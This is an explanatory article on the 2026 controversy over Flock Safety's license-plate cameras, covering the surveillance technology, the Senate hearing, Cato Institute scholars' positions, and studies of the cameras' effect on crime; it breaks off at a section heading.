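# The Cato Institute on Flock license-plate cameras: public safety, privacy and the limits it favors

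## How Flock's cameras work and why they became a national dispute

Flock Safety is an American company that makes automated license-plate readers (ALPRs), cameras that photograph passing vehicles, use software to read their plates, and store the time and place. Police use the readings to find stolen cars, missing people and suspects. But the cameras record every vehicle that passes, and the stored readings form a searchable history of where ordinary drivers have been. That history became the subject of a national dispute in the summer of 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, addressed the dispute in a series of articles and a podcast episode dated September 29.

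Plate readers are older than Flock. The U.S. Border Patrol began using them in the late 1990s, and police departments followed in the 2000s, at first mainly to fight car theft, according to *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. In a 2020 federal survey, every police department serving more than a million residents reported using them, compared with about 22 percent of departments of all sizes, according to the service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026).

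Flock was founded in 2017 and is based in Georgia. De Dora and Villegas Bravo (2026), who both work for advocacy groups that oppose the company's model, write in *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* that it sells plate readers, video cameras and gunfire locators to police and homeowners' associations. My Privacy Blog, which is also critical of Flock, says the company also sells to shops and other businesses, including the retailer Lowe's, the mall owner Simon Property Group and FedEx. Flock says its customers include more than 5,000 police agencies, Anderson (2026) reported in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, an August 21 NPR story.

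Flock's network is usually said to have more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and to record more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, cited these figures in an August 26 letter to the company, which his office published in *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns*, and attributed them to Flock's own boasts. The Congressional Research Service reported that, at the end of August, volunteers for an advocacy organization had mapped over 137,000 plate readers of all makes and attributed over 80 percent of them to Flock. That comes to at least 110,000 or so, close to the company's number. Twenty billion scans a month works out to about 5,500 per camera per day, or 57 a month for each person in the country, as Marlow (2026) calculated in *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, written testimony for the American Civil Liberties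 Union (ACLU). Individual totals vary widely, since someone who commutes past several cameras is scanned far more often than someone who rarely drives.

### One car through the system

When a car passes a Flock camera, the camera photographs the car and its surroundings. Software converts the license plate in the photo to text and adds the location, date and time. This record then goes to a cloud system that police customers can search.

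Flock's software also uses the same photograph to identify the car's make, model and color, along with features such as a bike rack or a bumper sticker. Flock calls this description a vehicle fingerprint. An officer who has no plate number can use it to look for the car.

The system also compares the plate with hot lists of wanted plates. The national list comes from the FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a clearinghouse of police records. One NCIC file lists stolen plates, and another lists stolen vehicles, vehicles used in felonies and vehicles that an agency seizes under a federal court order. The FBI extracts plate numbers from these files and from its files on people, refreshes the extract twice a day and sends it to police agencies, which load it into their readers. Agencies can add their own lists.

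When a plate matches, an officer gets an automatic alert, or hit, in real time. A hit does not by itself justify an arrest. The Congressional Research Service notes that the officer must first confirm that the record behind the hit is accurate and up to date. One reason is that the list refreshes twice a day, so a stolen car's plate can stay on a patrol car's list for hours after the owner gets the car back.

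Most cars produce no hit, but the system still stores their readings. In August 2026 Flock cut the default retention period from 30 days to seven, though customers control the period and can export records they want to keep. While the readings are stored, police can run a retrospective search, which checks them to learn where a vehicle has been.

Fortune (2026) gives an example from Providence, Rhode Island. After a shooting, investigators had no name or plate number, only a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates. They searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since December 1. One of the images showed the plate number, which led them to a car rental. Police traced the suspect to a storage unit in New Hampshire less than a week after the shooting.

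Flock customers can pool their records with other agencies, so a search can extend beyond one city. De Dora and Villegas Bravo point out that customers can do this without telling the public. In 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched data from more than 83,000 cameras in a case involving a suspected abortion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has made that search a central part of its criticism. Flock says that no single national database exists and that each customer owns its data and decides whether to share it. Flock may be right about who owns the records, but separate ownership makes little practical difference to a driver whose plate an agency looks up in pooled records.

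Police use the cameras in two ways, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. Live alerts notify them when a car they are already looking for passes a camera, while retrospective searches let them look up where any car has been, wanted or not. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described both uses in a 2020 report on plate readers.

The two uses need very different amounts of data. A system built only for alerts could delete every reading that didn't match as soon as it checked the plate, and would still catch stolen cars. Retrospective searches require keeping everyone's readings, because nobody knows in advance which car will matter. Without stored records, police would lose searches like the one in Providence, where a hot list could not have caught the Nissan at first because investigators did not have its plate number.

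### What AI adds

Reading plates with machine vision is now routine. Flock's newer tools let officers search the stored records in plain language, using a phrase such as "red pick up truck" to find matching vehicles. This saves labor, but it also brings up more people's records, since a loose description fits many cars.

Other tools look for patterns of travel. In February 2025 Flock announced Multi-State Insights, a feature that alerts police when "suspect vehicles" turn up in several states. Flock also offers a convoy search for vehicles that often appear together, and a search for vehicles seen at several chosen locations. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, argued for the ACLU that these features change the network's purpose from following up police suspicions to generating new ones. Flock's announcement could also mean that officers pick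 the suspect vehicles and the software only reports their travels. Stanley concedes that outsiders know nothing about how the algorithm works.

Later reporting makes the milder reading harder to defend. A WIRED investigation found that police can use a Flock tool called OS Investigate to search for people by their movements, without starting from a plate, name or crime, as Constantin (2026) summarized in *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement*. The tool also ranks a driver's "associates" by how often their cars appear at the same camera, according to Kresak (2026), in *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate*, an account of the same investigation. WIRED found 45 functions listed in code on Flock's website, including access to plate scans, arrest records, case files and 911 dispatch logs. The code is good evidence of what Flock built, but it doesn't show how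 often officers use it or how well it works.

Facial recognition is more contested. Flock has said for years that it does not use it, but its Condor video cameras can zoom in on people and follow motion. De Dora and Villegas Bravo note that officers who download footage can run it through their own facial recognition software.

### The law in brief

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts consider it a search when the government intrudes on a person's reasonable expectation of privacy or trespasses on a constitutionally protected space, such as a home. If police conduct is neither a search nor a seizure, the constitutional inquiry usually ends. If it is a search, police generally need a warrant from a judge, who may issue one only on probable cause, meaning a factual basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.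 Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard that requires specific facts, more than a hunch, and lets an officer stop a person briefly without a warrant.

Courts ordinarily hold that reading a plate in plain view is not a search, so most of the litigation is about whether police conduct a search when they query the database of stored readings. As of July 2025, no federal appeals court had decided that question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025). Congress has not passed a law specifically on police use of the readers, and state laws vary. In practice, officers at agencies that subscribe to Flock query its database without a warrant.

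### The backlash of 2026

The ACLU warned about Flock in early 2022, to little effect. That had changed by 2026, partly because the network had grown and partly because of a series of news reports about officers who had used plate readers to stalk former partners. By August the objections had spread well beyond civil-liberties groups, and some people were no longer waiting for their city councils to act.

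Anderson reviewed local news and found that vandals had damaged Flock cameras in at least 36 states. People sawed down the poles, painted over the lenses, drove into the cameras and shot at them. Others used legal methods. In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke taped a sign to a roof rake and held it in front of the camera near his house, copying a man in Florida who had used a pool skimmer. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, responded that vandals were committing a felony and that people with concerns should raise them with their city council.

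Many councils then dropped or rejected the cameras, but the published counts are easy to misread because they trace back to the same advocacy group, DeFlock, which measured different things at different times. On August 21 Anderson cited at least 100 cities that had switched off cameras or canceled contracts with Flock or similar companies. A week later Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*, cited more than 90 cities that had "moved to cancel or reject" Flock contracts. That count leaves out Flock's competitors but includes cities that rejected the cameras before installing any. By September 23 De Dora and Villegas Bravo cited more than 130 cities in 20 states that had ended contracts with Flock. The trend is clearly upward, but even the largest count is small compared with the more than 5,000 police agencies that Flock claims as users.

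Unusually, the cancellations crossed party lines. On August 26, Tempe, Arizona, which leans Democratic, turned off its cameras, and three hours later nearby Cave Creek, which leans Republican, did the same. Tempe's monthly audits had found no misuse, and its mayor, Corey Woods, acknowledged that the cameras had helped the police but said "the risk of misuse is too great." Cave Creek had just had a camera stolen, and it also objected to the network's design, which let outside agencies search the data its cameras collected.

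Hawley opened a Senate investigation of Flock that same day, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the highest level of backlash to date. Within hours Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, promised a bill against the company. "I don't know if Flock has broken the law," Hawley wrote in *Hawley Op-Ed* two days later, but he argued that Americans' only protection was, in effect, one company's internal policies. On September 3 Hawley widened the investigation to Motorola Solutions, Verkada and Axon Enterprise, which sell competing systems.

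By then the cameras had entered the midterm campaign. In Michigan, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, Abdul El-Sayed, posted a video tying the Republican candidate, Mike Rogers, to the cameras, according to Axios's *Flock camera backlash adds fuel to midterm anti-AI frenzy* (2026). The right was divided over Flock. The commentator Tucker Carlson mocked Langley on air, according to Gizmodo, while President Trump backed the cameras, saying that the police support them. Reason's *Trump backs Flock cameras, continuing his long-time support for unchecked police power* (2026) criticized his position. Flock replied to Tempe that when a city removes a working tool, cases take longer to solve and victims wait longer for justice.

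### The Senate hearing

Hawley's September 23 hearing, titled "Always Watching: Flock's Nationwide AI Surveillance Network", took place before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which he chairs. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Always Watching* (2026) lists five witnesses: Lindsey Isaacs, a driver from Palm Coast, Florida; Alasdair Whitney, legislative counsel at the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm; Ross Teeple, the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona; Benn Jordan, a cybersecurity engineer from Atlanta; and Chad Marlow of the ACLU.

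Hawley had also invited the chief executives of Flock, Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada, but all four declined, leaving no one from the industry on the panel. The panel's one police witness had already dropped Flock. Flock sent a letter instead of testifying, agreeing that Congress should create a federal framework for the cameras, according to a press release from Hawley's office. Verkada told reporters that it runs no national network and that its customers can see only their own data.

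In *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*, Figueroa (2026) reported Isaacs's account of being arrested over a crash that killed three people. A Flock camera had photographed Isaacs's black Dodge Durango about three miles from the scene, but a witness had described the car in the crash as a maroon Durango. Police arrested Isaacs anyway on three counts of vehicular homicide, and Isaacs spent 13 days in jail, the first three in solitary confinement, before prosecutors dropped the charges. On this account, the camera correctly recorded the car and its location, but investigators drew the wrong conclusion, which better plate-reading software would not have prevented.

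Sheriff Teeple complained that Flock had not been candid. Residents had worried that the images showed recognizable people. When Teeple raised this with Flock, the company said the resolution was too low for that, but Teeple told the senators that the people were recognizable. After further questions went unanswered, the county dropped its contract.

Marlow made the fullest argument against the network. In written testimony, Marlow said that police have had plate readers for decades, but that no staff of human reviewers could search tens of billions of scans. AI makes that search easy, Marlow argued, and can reveal which doctors, churches or political meetings a person visits. Marlow's main worry was the effect on people who have done nothing wrong, such as a man with a drinking problem who skips the Tuesday meeting of Alcoholics Anonymous at his church because a camera might reveal the pattern.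 That risk depends on how long the records are kept. With Flock's seven-day default, a weekly meeting would show up only once or twice, too seldom to look like a habit, but a city that keeps records for months, or an agency that exports them, would have the pattern Marlow describes.

Whitney asked for less than Marlow's organization, which campaigns to get the cameras removed. Whitney wanted officials to get a warrant, in most cases, before looking at historical location data, and called that "the bare minimum". Under that rule, the cameras could stay on, and police could still find a missing child or a stolen car. Jordan told the senators that Flock did not protect its stored data well enough, though it had lately begun to take the problem more seriously. Jordan also said vendors should have to undergo independent testing.

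Senators of both parties mostly agreed with the witnesses. Hawley told people who had not heard of Flock that "Flock's probably heard of you," and complained that the system logs every citizen like a criminal, without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether the cameras could track women who travel for abortions. Marlow said they easily could, and Hawley added that they could also track people who attend gun shows. Richard Durbin of Illinois, the panel's senior Democrat, thought a balance between privacy and security was possible and wanted Congress to find it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, came closest to defending the technology, saying that cameras in Alabama had helped save people in danger but had also been abused in some cases, Roll Call reported in *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026).

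House members had introduced at least four bills by the day of the hearing. On October 2, Sanders, Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed with the Ban Flock Act. It would bar federal agencies from using or accessing plate-reader data, as Rowe (2026) reported in *AOC, Sanders, Merkley roll out bill to ban Flock cameras*. Hawley announced the Stop Flock Abuse Act, which would leave the cameras in place and set safeguards for their use.

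## What the Cato episode says, and who speaks for Cato

Cato released *The Controversy Over Flock Cameras* (2026) on September 29, six days after Hawley's hearing, as the fourth episode of its weekly podcast. Laura Bondank-Harmon hosts, and the guest is Clark Neily, Cato's senior vice president for legal studies, who specializes in constitutional law and police accountability. Cato warns that its AI-generated transcript of the episode may contain errors. The claims examined here come from the episode's opening and Neily's first answer.

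A narrator begins by asking how much privacy and freedom people would give up "in the name of security." The narrator grants that Flock cameras help police solve cases, then asks how much of everyday life the government should be able to watch. An unnamed member of the public worries instead that a handful of technology companies will know where everyone goes. The transcript attributes the rest of the opening to the narrator, but it jumps between topics and may be a string of news clips, which would explain why one of the figures was weeks out of date.

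Bondank-Harmon first asks what a plate reader is. Neily describes it as a relatively new technology, a camera in a public place that records passing traffic, including license plates and, increasingly, other identifying details such as a particular bumper sticker. Neily gives the example of police searching the database of stored images after a crime to find which vehicles left the scene during a certain window of time, and adds, "That's the theory, anyway."

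"Relatively new" is only partly right, since the Border Patrol was reading plates in the late 1990s. The newer part, which Neily goes on to describe, is a large store of images that police can search by a car's appearance as well as its plate. The example is a retrospective search that starts from a place and a time instead of a suspect, so the first result is a list of every driver who left the area, nearly all of them innocent. Detectives would then have to narrow the list, as the tip about a gray Nissan let them do in Providence. So even the intended use involves police looking at the movements of people they have no reason to suspect.

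### How the opening's claims hold up

The narrator says Flock operates over 120,000 plate readers. Schlott (2026), a Cato media fellow, attributes that number to the company in a New York Post article, *Dems and Republicans Unite Behind a Common Enemy*. Carter (2026) also uses it in a Bloomberg column, *America's surveillance problem is much bigger than Flock*, and the volunteers' map of plate readers is roughly consistent with it.

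Matthew Cavedon, who directs Cato's Project on Criminal Justice, gave a higher number on the Ash Center's *Terms of Engagement* (2026), a Harvard podcast, where he said the count was "actually up to about 135,000 cameras." He presented this as growth from 120,000, but the two numbers probably measure different things. He traced both to DeFlock, whose map also includes other companies' readers.

The episode's figure of "more than 20 cities" moving to cancel their contracts was true but badly out of date. Fight for the Future's *Fighting Flock talking points demands Outline* (2026), a campaign document from August, already counted over two dozen cities that had switched off or canceled their cameras, including Austin, Denver and Evanston, Illinois. On August 18, Laperruque (2026), in *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow*, wrote of dozens of canceled contracts. By the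 week before the episode, De Dora and Villegas Bravo were citing more than 130. Even allowing for the different ways of counting, the episode's figure would have led listeners to greatly underestimate the backlash.

The narrator also states as fact that three former sheriff's deputies in Georgia used Flock cameras to stalk people, but doesn't name the deputies or their county. That makes the example hard to check, though this kind of misuse is well documented. The Institute for Justice (2026), the law firm whose counsel testified to the Senate, describes a separate Georgia case in which a police chief tracked an ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. Schlott cited the firm's count of 39 cases of romantic stalking by police in five years. Two weeks later, Cavedon cited a New York Times report on 41 officers indicted for misusing the systems.

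The next claim is that dozens of drivers say police have pulled them over unfairly, some at gunpoint, because of "alleged misuse" of the readers. Schlott reports a stop in Sherwood, Arkansas, where officers held a couple with a month-old baby at gunpoint after a Flock camera wrongly flagged their car as stolen. The officers used the alert for its intended purpose, but the alert was wrong, so "misuse" doesn't describe that case. The difference matters for any remedy, because an audit log may expose an officer who stalks someone but won't prevent a false alert.

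The episode's most constitutionally significant claim is that the government can track a trip to the grocery store, the doctor or the movies "without a warrant or probable cause." This accurately describes what police do, and the Texas Tribune reports the same. The word "track" could mislead, though, because a plate reader records a car only where there is a camera. A trip appears as a few separate sightings, and a driver in a town with few cameras may leave hardly any trace.

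Judges have begun to disagree about whether the Constitution permits these searches. Wheeler, who was an expert witness for drivers challenging the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, writes in *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant* that the trial judge ruled against the drivers but warned that such surveillance could become too intrusive. Within days of the episode's release, a federal judge in a different case ruled a warrantless Flock search unconstitutional and excluded the evidence, according to headlines that the Institute for Justice collected.

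The narrator also says Flock is changing its cameras in response to the complaints. The clearest change that summer was the shorter default retention period. Michael Soyfer, an attorney at the Institute for Justice, called the company's August proposals "half measures" that would not protect innocent people from warrantless mass surveillance.

### Cato and limited government

Cato's scholars write studies, newspaper columns and magazine articles on subjects from taxes and trade to immigration and criminal justice, and its lawyers file briefs in court cases. As libertarians, they generally want individuals to have wide freedom and the state to have narrow powers, which they often call limited government. In the dispute over Flock, the phrase concerns how much power police should have over people they do not suspect of anything.

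Mike Fox, a Cato legal fellow, is the bluntest. Fox (2026) writes in *The Digital Panopticon* that the Constitution was designed to limit the government's efficiency to preserve liberty, and that a free society "deliberately accepts a baseline of risk." On this view, proof that the cameras solve crimes would not settle whether police should have them. Fox also thinks institutions inevitably abuse their power, and so puts little faith in supervising its use. Cavedon's starting point is more democratic. He told his Harvard hosts that taxpayers buy the cameras, elected officials set the rules, and law enforcement "is there to serve us."

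Fox favors limited government but still wants Congress to pass a statute with a private right of action, which would let drivers sue the companies whose systems misidentify them. Fox would also restrict how cities spend federal money. Fox supports federal action because the databases of local camera networks merge into a national one. The argument has some force, since a city with strict rules cannot protect its residents from cameras in the next town. Cavedon also sees a role for Congress and the courts but leaves more to local choice. He says that communities should weigh the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and that rural Kentucky and Manhattan may reasonably reach different answers.

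So it matters whether either of them speaks for the institute. Fox's writing is published under Fox's own name, and the Cato Institute's press office promoted the August post by offering reporters an interview with its author. Cavedon often says "we", which makes it less clear whether he is speaking for himself or for Cato. For example, he says "we have urged Congress and the courts" to end qualified immunity, a doctrine that shields officials from many civil-rights suits.

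The Cato Institute did take its own position in the Norfolk case, in an amicus brief, which is an argument submitted to a court by someone outside the case. Cato argues that Norfolk's network is the kind of sophisticated surveillance that can violate the Fourth Amendment. It compares the threat to general warrants, which let British officials search Americans' homes and papers without a specific suspicion. Cato's position in the brief is about the Constitution, so the policy proposals in the signed pieces are best credited to the people who signed them.

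People affiliated with Cato made different arguments on the episode. Stephen Richer, who co-hosts the Harvard podcast and is also a legal fellow at Cato, made the case for the cameras. He said that police have more crimes than they can investigate, and that a defender would answer that stalking by officers is the exception. Cavedon, who comes from a law enforcement family, agreed that public safety was a real concern and did not entirely reject the idea that reforms could deal with the abuses.

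### Five texts, from August to November

Cato's writers made their case more fully in five pieces, two before the episode and three after it. Fox's August 13 post responds to Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, who had defended Flock in *The Atlantic*. Fox argues that mass surveillance threatens a free society even if it reduces crime. Fox praises Chandler, Arizona, for discontinuing its Flock cameras, says other governments should do the same, and describes bills in Congress as a way of "dismantling this dragnet."

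Fox returned to the subject on October 21 in the *Chicago Sun-Times*. In *Restrict Surveillance Systems before America Falls down an Orwellian Abyss*, Fox (2026) argues that abuse inevitably follows wherever dragnet databases exist. The record does not show that abuse is inevitable in any one city. Tempe's monthly audits found no misuse, although audits can miss a search for which an officer gave a false but plausible reason. The prediction is much safer for a system with thousands of police agencies, and several dozen known cases already support it.

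Cavedon's interview with the Ash Center, dated August 25, is milder in its recommendations but not in its description of the technology. Cavedon says "license plate reader" no longer describes these devices, and calls them "people readers." WIRED's reporting on OS Investigate, Flock's tool for searching by movement, gives him some support. But he goes further, describing an officer who uses a photograph of a named man to find every vehicle the man has appeared in. That would require something like facial recognition, which Flock says it does not use. A milder label, "movement readers," would fit the evidence better.

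Much of the interview concerns how the cameras spread. Cavedon says they arrived piecemeal, one contract and one software update at a time, with little public scrutiny. A law in his own state, South Carolina, requires the transportation department's permission for devices that monitor public roads, but the department's head said it had never approved the state police's network. Cavedon argues that when several agencies share responsibility, residents do not know whom to hold accountable.

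Richer was more optimistic about the same history. Richer said that voters do not decide every police purchase, but that elected governments had bought the cameras, journalists had exposed the problems, and some cities were now taking the cameras down. Cavedon accepted part of this and said he was encouraged by the public debate. But he worried about what police and the company might do as they lost that debate, and he cited reports that some agencies had begun monitoring anti-Flock accounts on social media.

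On October 6, a week after the podcast episode, Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026) argued in *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance* that Flock promised to read plates but built a system that can track dissenters, and that the law has not caught up. The article, published in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, opens with an imagined woman driving to a protest. The podcast's host shares the byline and is therefore an advocate in this dispute. Neily's interview was a conversation between colleagues, and listeners won't find the strongest case for the cameras there.

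The last piece, from November 13, is Best (2026) in Cato's magazine, *Free Society*. *Surveillance Creep, from Nogales to Pawtucket* presents the backlash as a challenge to powers that communities on the border have known for years. Nogales is on Arizona's border with Mexico, and Pawtucket is in Rhode Island, more than two thousand miles away. Plate readers likewise spread from the Border Patrol to city police. They reached many people who had never lived under this kind of monitoring, which helps explain why the objections grew so suddenly.

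Best adds that some of the dissent comes from inside law enforcement. Sheriff Teeple is one example. But Cavedon describes a council meeting at which a city canceled its Flock contract and two officers in the audience quit on the spot because they wanted to keep the cameras.

### Objecting to the camera or to the search

Cato's speakers differ in what they object to as well as in tone. Patrick Eddington, a Cato senior fellow, told Schlott that it is "absolutely constitutionally problematic" for the government to collect this data on people going about their daily lives, with no sign of a crime. He objects to the recording itself. Cavedon calls himself "a little bit less skeptical of these cameras existing than some folks," because they can help in emergencies. He mainly objects to searching the stored history without a judge's approval.

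If Eddington is right, requiring a warrant for each search would not prevent the harm, which occurs when the camera records a driver whom nobody suspects. Cavedon's position would allow the cameras to stay on and let police search old records with a warrant, or without one in an emergency such as a kidnapping.

A viewer of the Harvard podcast challenged Cavedon's position by comparing it to letting the government open and scan everyone's mail, just in case, and then requiring a warrant to read the scans. Most people would presumably object to the scanning, whatever rules governed the reading. Cavedon replied, without rebutting the comparison, that judges already approve many warrants on flimsy evidence. He said that even the best outcome he could imagine, with warrants, a 30-day limit on most records and independent control over access, was "still just not that great."

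## Do the cameras reduce crime, and would that justify them?

Charles Fain Lehman, whose essay "In Defense of Flock" prompted Mike Fox's August post, argues that cameras reduce crime by helping police catch criminals. He reasons that offenders in prison cannot commit more crimes outside it, and that other people are less likely to offend if they expect to get caught. He says this "probably" works in practice. Techdirt's *Area (Atlantic) Columnist Decides Now Is The Time To Start Defending Flock* quotes that passage to mock it.

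Lehman accepts that the general worry about mass surveillance is "sound" but wants "smart regulation, not bans." He suggests a 30-day limit on storing readings, restricted access, a supervisor's approval, logged searches and penalties for misuse. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a libertarian reply to Lehman, is the source for these details and checks the American studies he cites one at a time.

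The Manhattan Institute, where Lehman works, also publishes City Journal, which has been less guarded. Its newsletter *Police Tech's PR Problem* (2026) called for strong safeguards but said the benefits of police technology "should dwarf any abuses in magnitude." Its September article *Stop Freaking Out About Flock* (2026) called the uproar "a classic moral panic."

The defense therefore holds only if a higher chance of being caught deters crime, plate readers raise that chance, and the loss of privacy is small or rules can keep it small.

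### What Fox concedes

Fox says Lehman "rightly recognizes" that the certainty of getting caught is a potent deterrent, and calls this a foundational principle of criminology. He also says everyone wants less crime. He does not concede that plate readers make offenders more likely to be caught, but he cites no crime study to dispute it. His complaints about the cameras' performance are about misread plates and the stops that follow.

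Fox then accuses Lehman of treating surveillance as a "technological panacea" and of ignoring the trade-off with liberty. Neither charge fits Lehman's essay, where he calls plate readers "one among many tools" and proposes limits on them because he sees a trade-off. The two actually disagree about whether reducing crime can justify recording everyone's movements at all. Lehman thinks it can if there are rules, while Fox calls that premise authoritarian.

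### The evidence before 2026

The strongest experiments are more than a decade old and tested license-plate readers mounted on patrol cars. In *License plate reader (LPR) police patrols in crime hot spots*, Lum, Hibdon, Cave and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 15 of 30 hot spots in two jurisdictions to patrols with readers. Officers swept each area for wanted plates, then parked and watched from a fixed spot. The researchers found no deterrent effect during the patrols or in the 30 days afterward.

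Another randomized experiment, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), was more encouraging because police recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests. But theft did not decline, according to the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, who reviewed this research in City Journal.

That result is awkward for the deterrence argument, because thieves kept stealing even though they were more likely to be caught. In *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*, Carr offers a possible reason. In one trial, readers produced more hits than officers who looked up plates by hand, yet car theft fell afterward only where officers had worked by hand. Carr suspects that residents noticed the manual checks more. Each hot spot also got only eight hours of patrols over the whole study. A plate reader won't deter a thief who doesn't know about it, but it can still help police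 catch him.

Flock's cameras stand on poles and run all day, so the patrol-car trials are weak evidence of their effects. Researchers had studied fixed cameras in a few cities, including Charlotte, North Carolina, where Christopher Koper and Cynthia Lum found in 2019 that police solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras. But once they accounted for differences between the cases, the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance, and the number of cameras in an area had almost no relationship to the number of cases solved.

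Atlantic City, New Jersey, put fixed license-plate readers on every road in and out. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An evaluation of a major expansion in automated license plate reader technology*, found fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes afterward, but no drop in violent crime overall. In *A cop's case for Flock*, police officer Ned Donovan (2026) puts the drop in monthly car thefts at 20 percent and in property crimes at 34 percent. He says 72 stops that followed alerts turned up 40 stolen vehicles and nine stolen plates.

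However, Atlantic City had started a separate crime-fighting program in the same month, and the study had no comparison city. Reason Foundation points out that most kinds of crime were falling nationally at the time. Car theft was the exception, so the drop in car theft is the most interesting of the city's results, although the other program could also have caused it.

Lehman adds to this thin record with studies of ordinary surveillance cameras abroad. Crime fell by about 19 percent in Medellín, Colombia, by 25 percent in Stockholm subway stations and by 20 percent in parts of Montevideo, Uruguay, after cameras were installed. A study of China found that nearly tripling the number of cameras per person reduced crime by about 10 percent. Techdirt objects that no one should trust Chinese crime statistics, but that would discredit only the China study.

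Reason Foundation has the better objection, which is that these studies measure how a visible camera affects people in a limited space, such as a subway platform, and don't measure the effect of a searchable record of where cars have been. The studies may count against Lehman, because if ordinary cameras reduce crime by a fifth, a city could install those and do without the searchable record.

### The 2026 study of car theft

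In August 2026, within days of Lehman's essay, Mourtgos and Adams posted a much larger study on CrimRxiv, a site for criminology papers. Tokson (2026) notes in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that defenders of the cameras now cite it. Mourtgos and Adams call it the first evaluation of fixed plate-reader networks. They overlook earlier studies of Charlotte and Atlantic City, but nobody had used a national sample before.

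Mourtgos and Adams studied 216 police agencies that switched on their first Flock cameras at different times between 2017 and 2023. Using monthly FBI data, they compared the change in car theft at each agency with the change over the same months at agencies without cameras. Matthew West, a researcher at the Institute for Justice who reviewed the paper, says the comparison group had 3,108 agencies, although Mourtgos and Adams mention 1,800 in their article. The typical agency with cameras had six in the first month and 23 after a year.

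*ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (West, 2026) reviews the main estimates and shows how far each can support a claim about the cameras.

| Outcome in the first year | Estimated change | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Car thefts | Down 11% | Thefts were already falling, relative to other agencies, in the four months before |
| Car thefts relative to other property crime | Down 5.2% | Little, since earlier trends were similar |
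| Share of car thefts that end in an arrest | Up 15.9% | The rise began three months before the cameras |
| Recovery time for cars that police recovered | Down 0.28 days | No improvement across all stolen cars |

The design assumes that agencies with and without cameras would have followed similar trends if nobody had bought any. For arrests and the raw number of thefts, the trends had diverged before the cameras went live. A police department worried about car theft might assign more detectives, make more arrests and order cameras around the same time. Thefts would then fall even if the cameras did nothing. Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge this problem for arrests. Also, only 168 of the 216 agencies had data from both before and after the cameras arrived.

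West's employer campaigns against warrantless plate-reader searches, but the critique relies on the paper's own tables. Mourtgos and Adams have a partial answer, because other property crime did not fall in the same way, so a general drop in crime cannot explain their result. The decline in car theft also lasted through the year. But a campaign aimed only at car theft would produce the same pattern.

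The 5.2 percent estimate is the most reliable, and West accepts that it could count as credible evidence of an effect. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) goes too far in saying that the paper did not demonstrate a causal effect, if that means the paper offers no good evidence of one. The cameras probably reduce car theft, by closer to 5 percent than 10 percent.

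The gain in arrests looks smaller in absolute terms. Police solve about 8.2 percent of reported car thefts with an arrest, and Donovan calculates that a 15.9 percent improvement would raise the national rate to 9.5 percent, or roughly one more arrest for every 77 thefts. If so small a change deterred thieves, they must have believed the cameras were more effective than they are. That is possible, since a visible camera can frighten people who don't know how few thefts lead to an arrest.

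The paper did not examine violent crime. It therefore leaves out the murders, kidnappings and shootings that defenders usually mention first.

### Flock's own numbers

Flock Safety promotes the study as independent. Its *Independent Study* (2026) says that the company did not fund the research or shape the results, but did supply the records of when each agency's cameras went live. The crime figures came from the FBI, so Flock's role does not seem to disqualify the study. The company adds that the decline was largest in places with the most car theft, and concludes that the cameras help most where the problem is worst. But cities tend to buy cameras when theft is unusually high, and unusually high theft often falls without any intervention.

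Flock's own claim is much larger. In early 2024 the company announced that its technology was instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. Flock employees did the study behind that figure, and one of the two academics who oversaw it later questioned its methods, according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. Flock Safety's *How many crimes do automated license plate readers (ALPRs) solve, anyway?* explains that the study relied mainly on a survey of Flock's customers, combined with FBI data.

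By 2026 Flock's claim had grown to a million crimes "solved" in a year. CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* (2026) reported that Flock's own methodology undercut that claim. *Please don't let Flock turn you against police cameras* (2026), a column by Bloomberg writer Justin Fox, gives Flock's more careful wording, that the cameras "supported more than 1 million investigations" and assisted in 20 percent of cleared cases. "Supported" could arguably include a search in which an officer looks up a plate and learns nothing useful.

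In another company survey, more than 40 percent of Flock agencies said the technology was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. Mourtgos and Adams found no improvement in recoveries when they counted all stolen vehicles. Both findings can be true, because a camera may photograph a stolen car that its owner or a patrol officer would have found anyway.

### How many readings produce a hit

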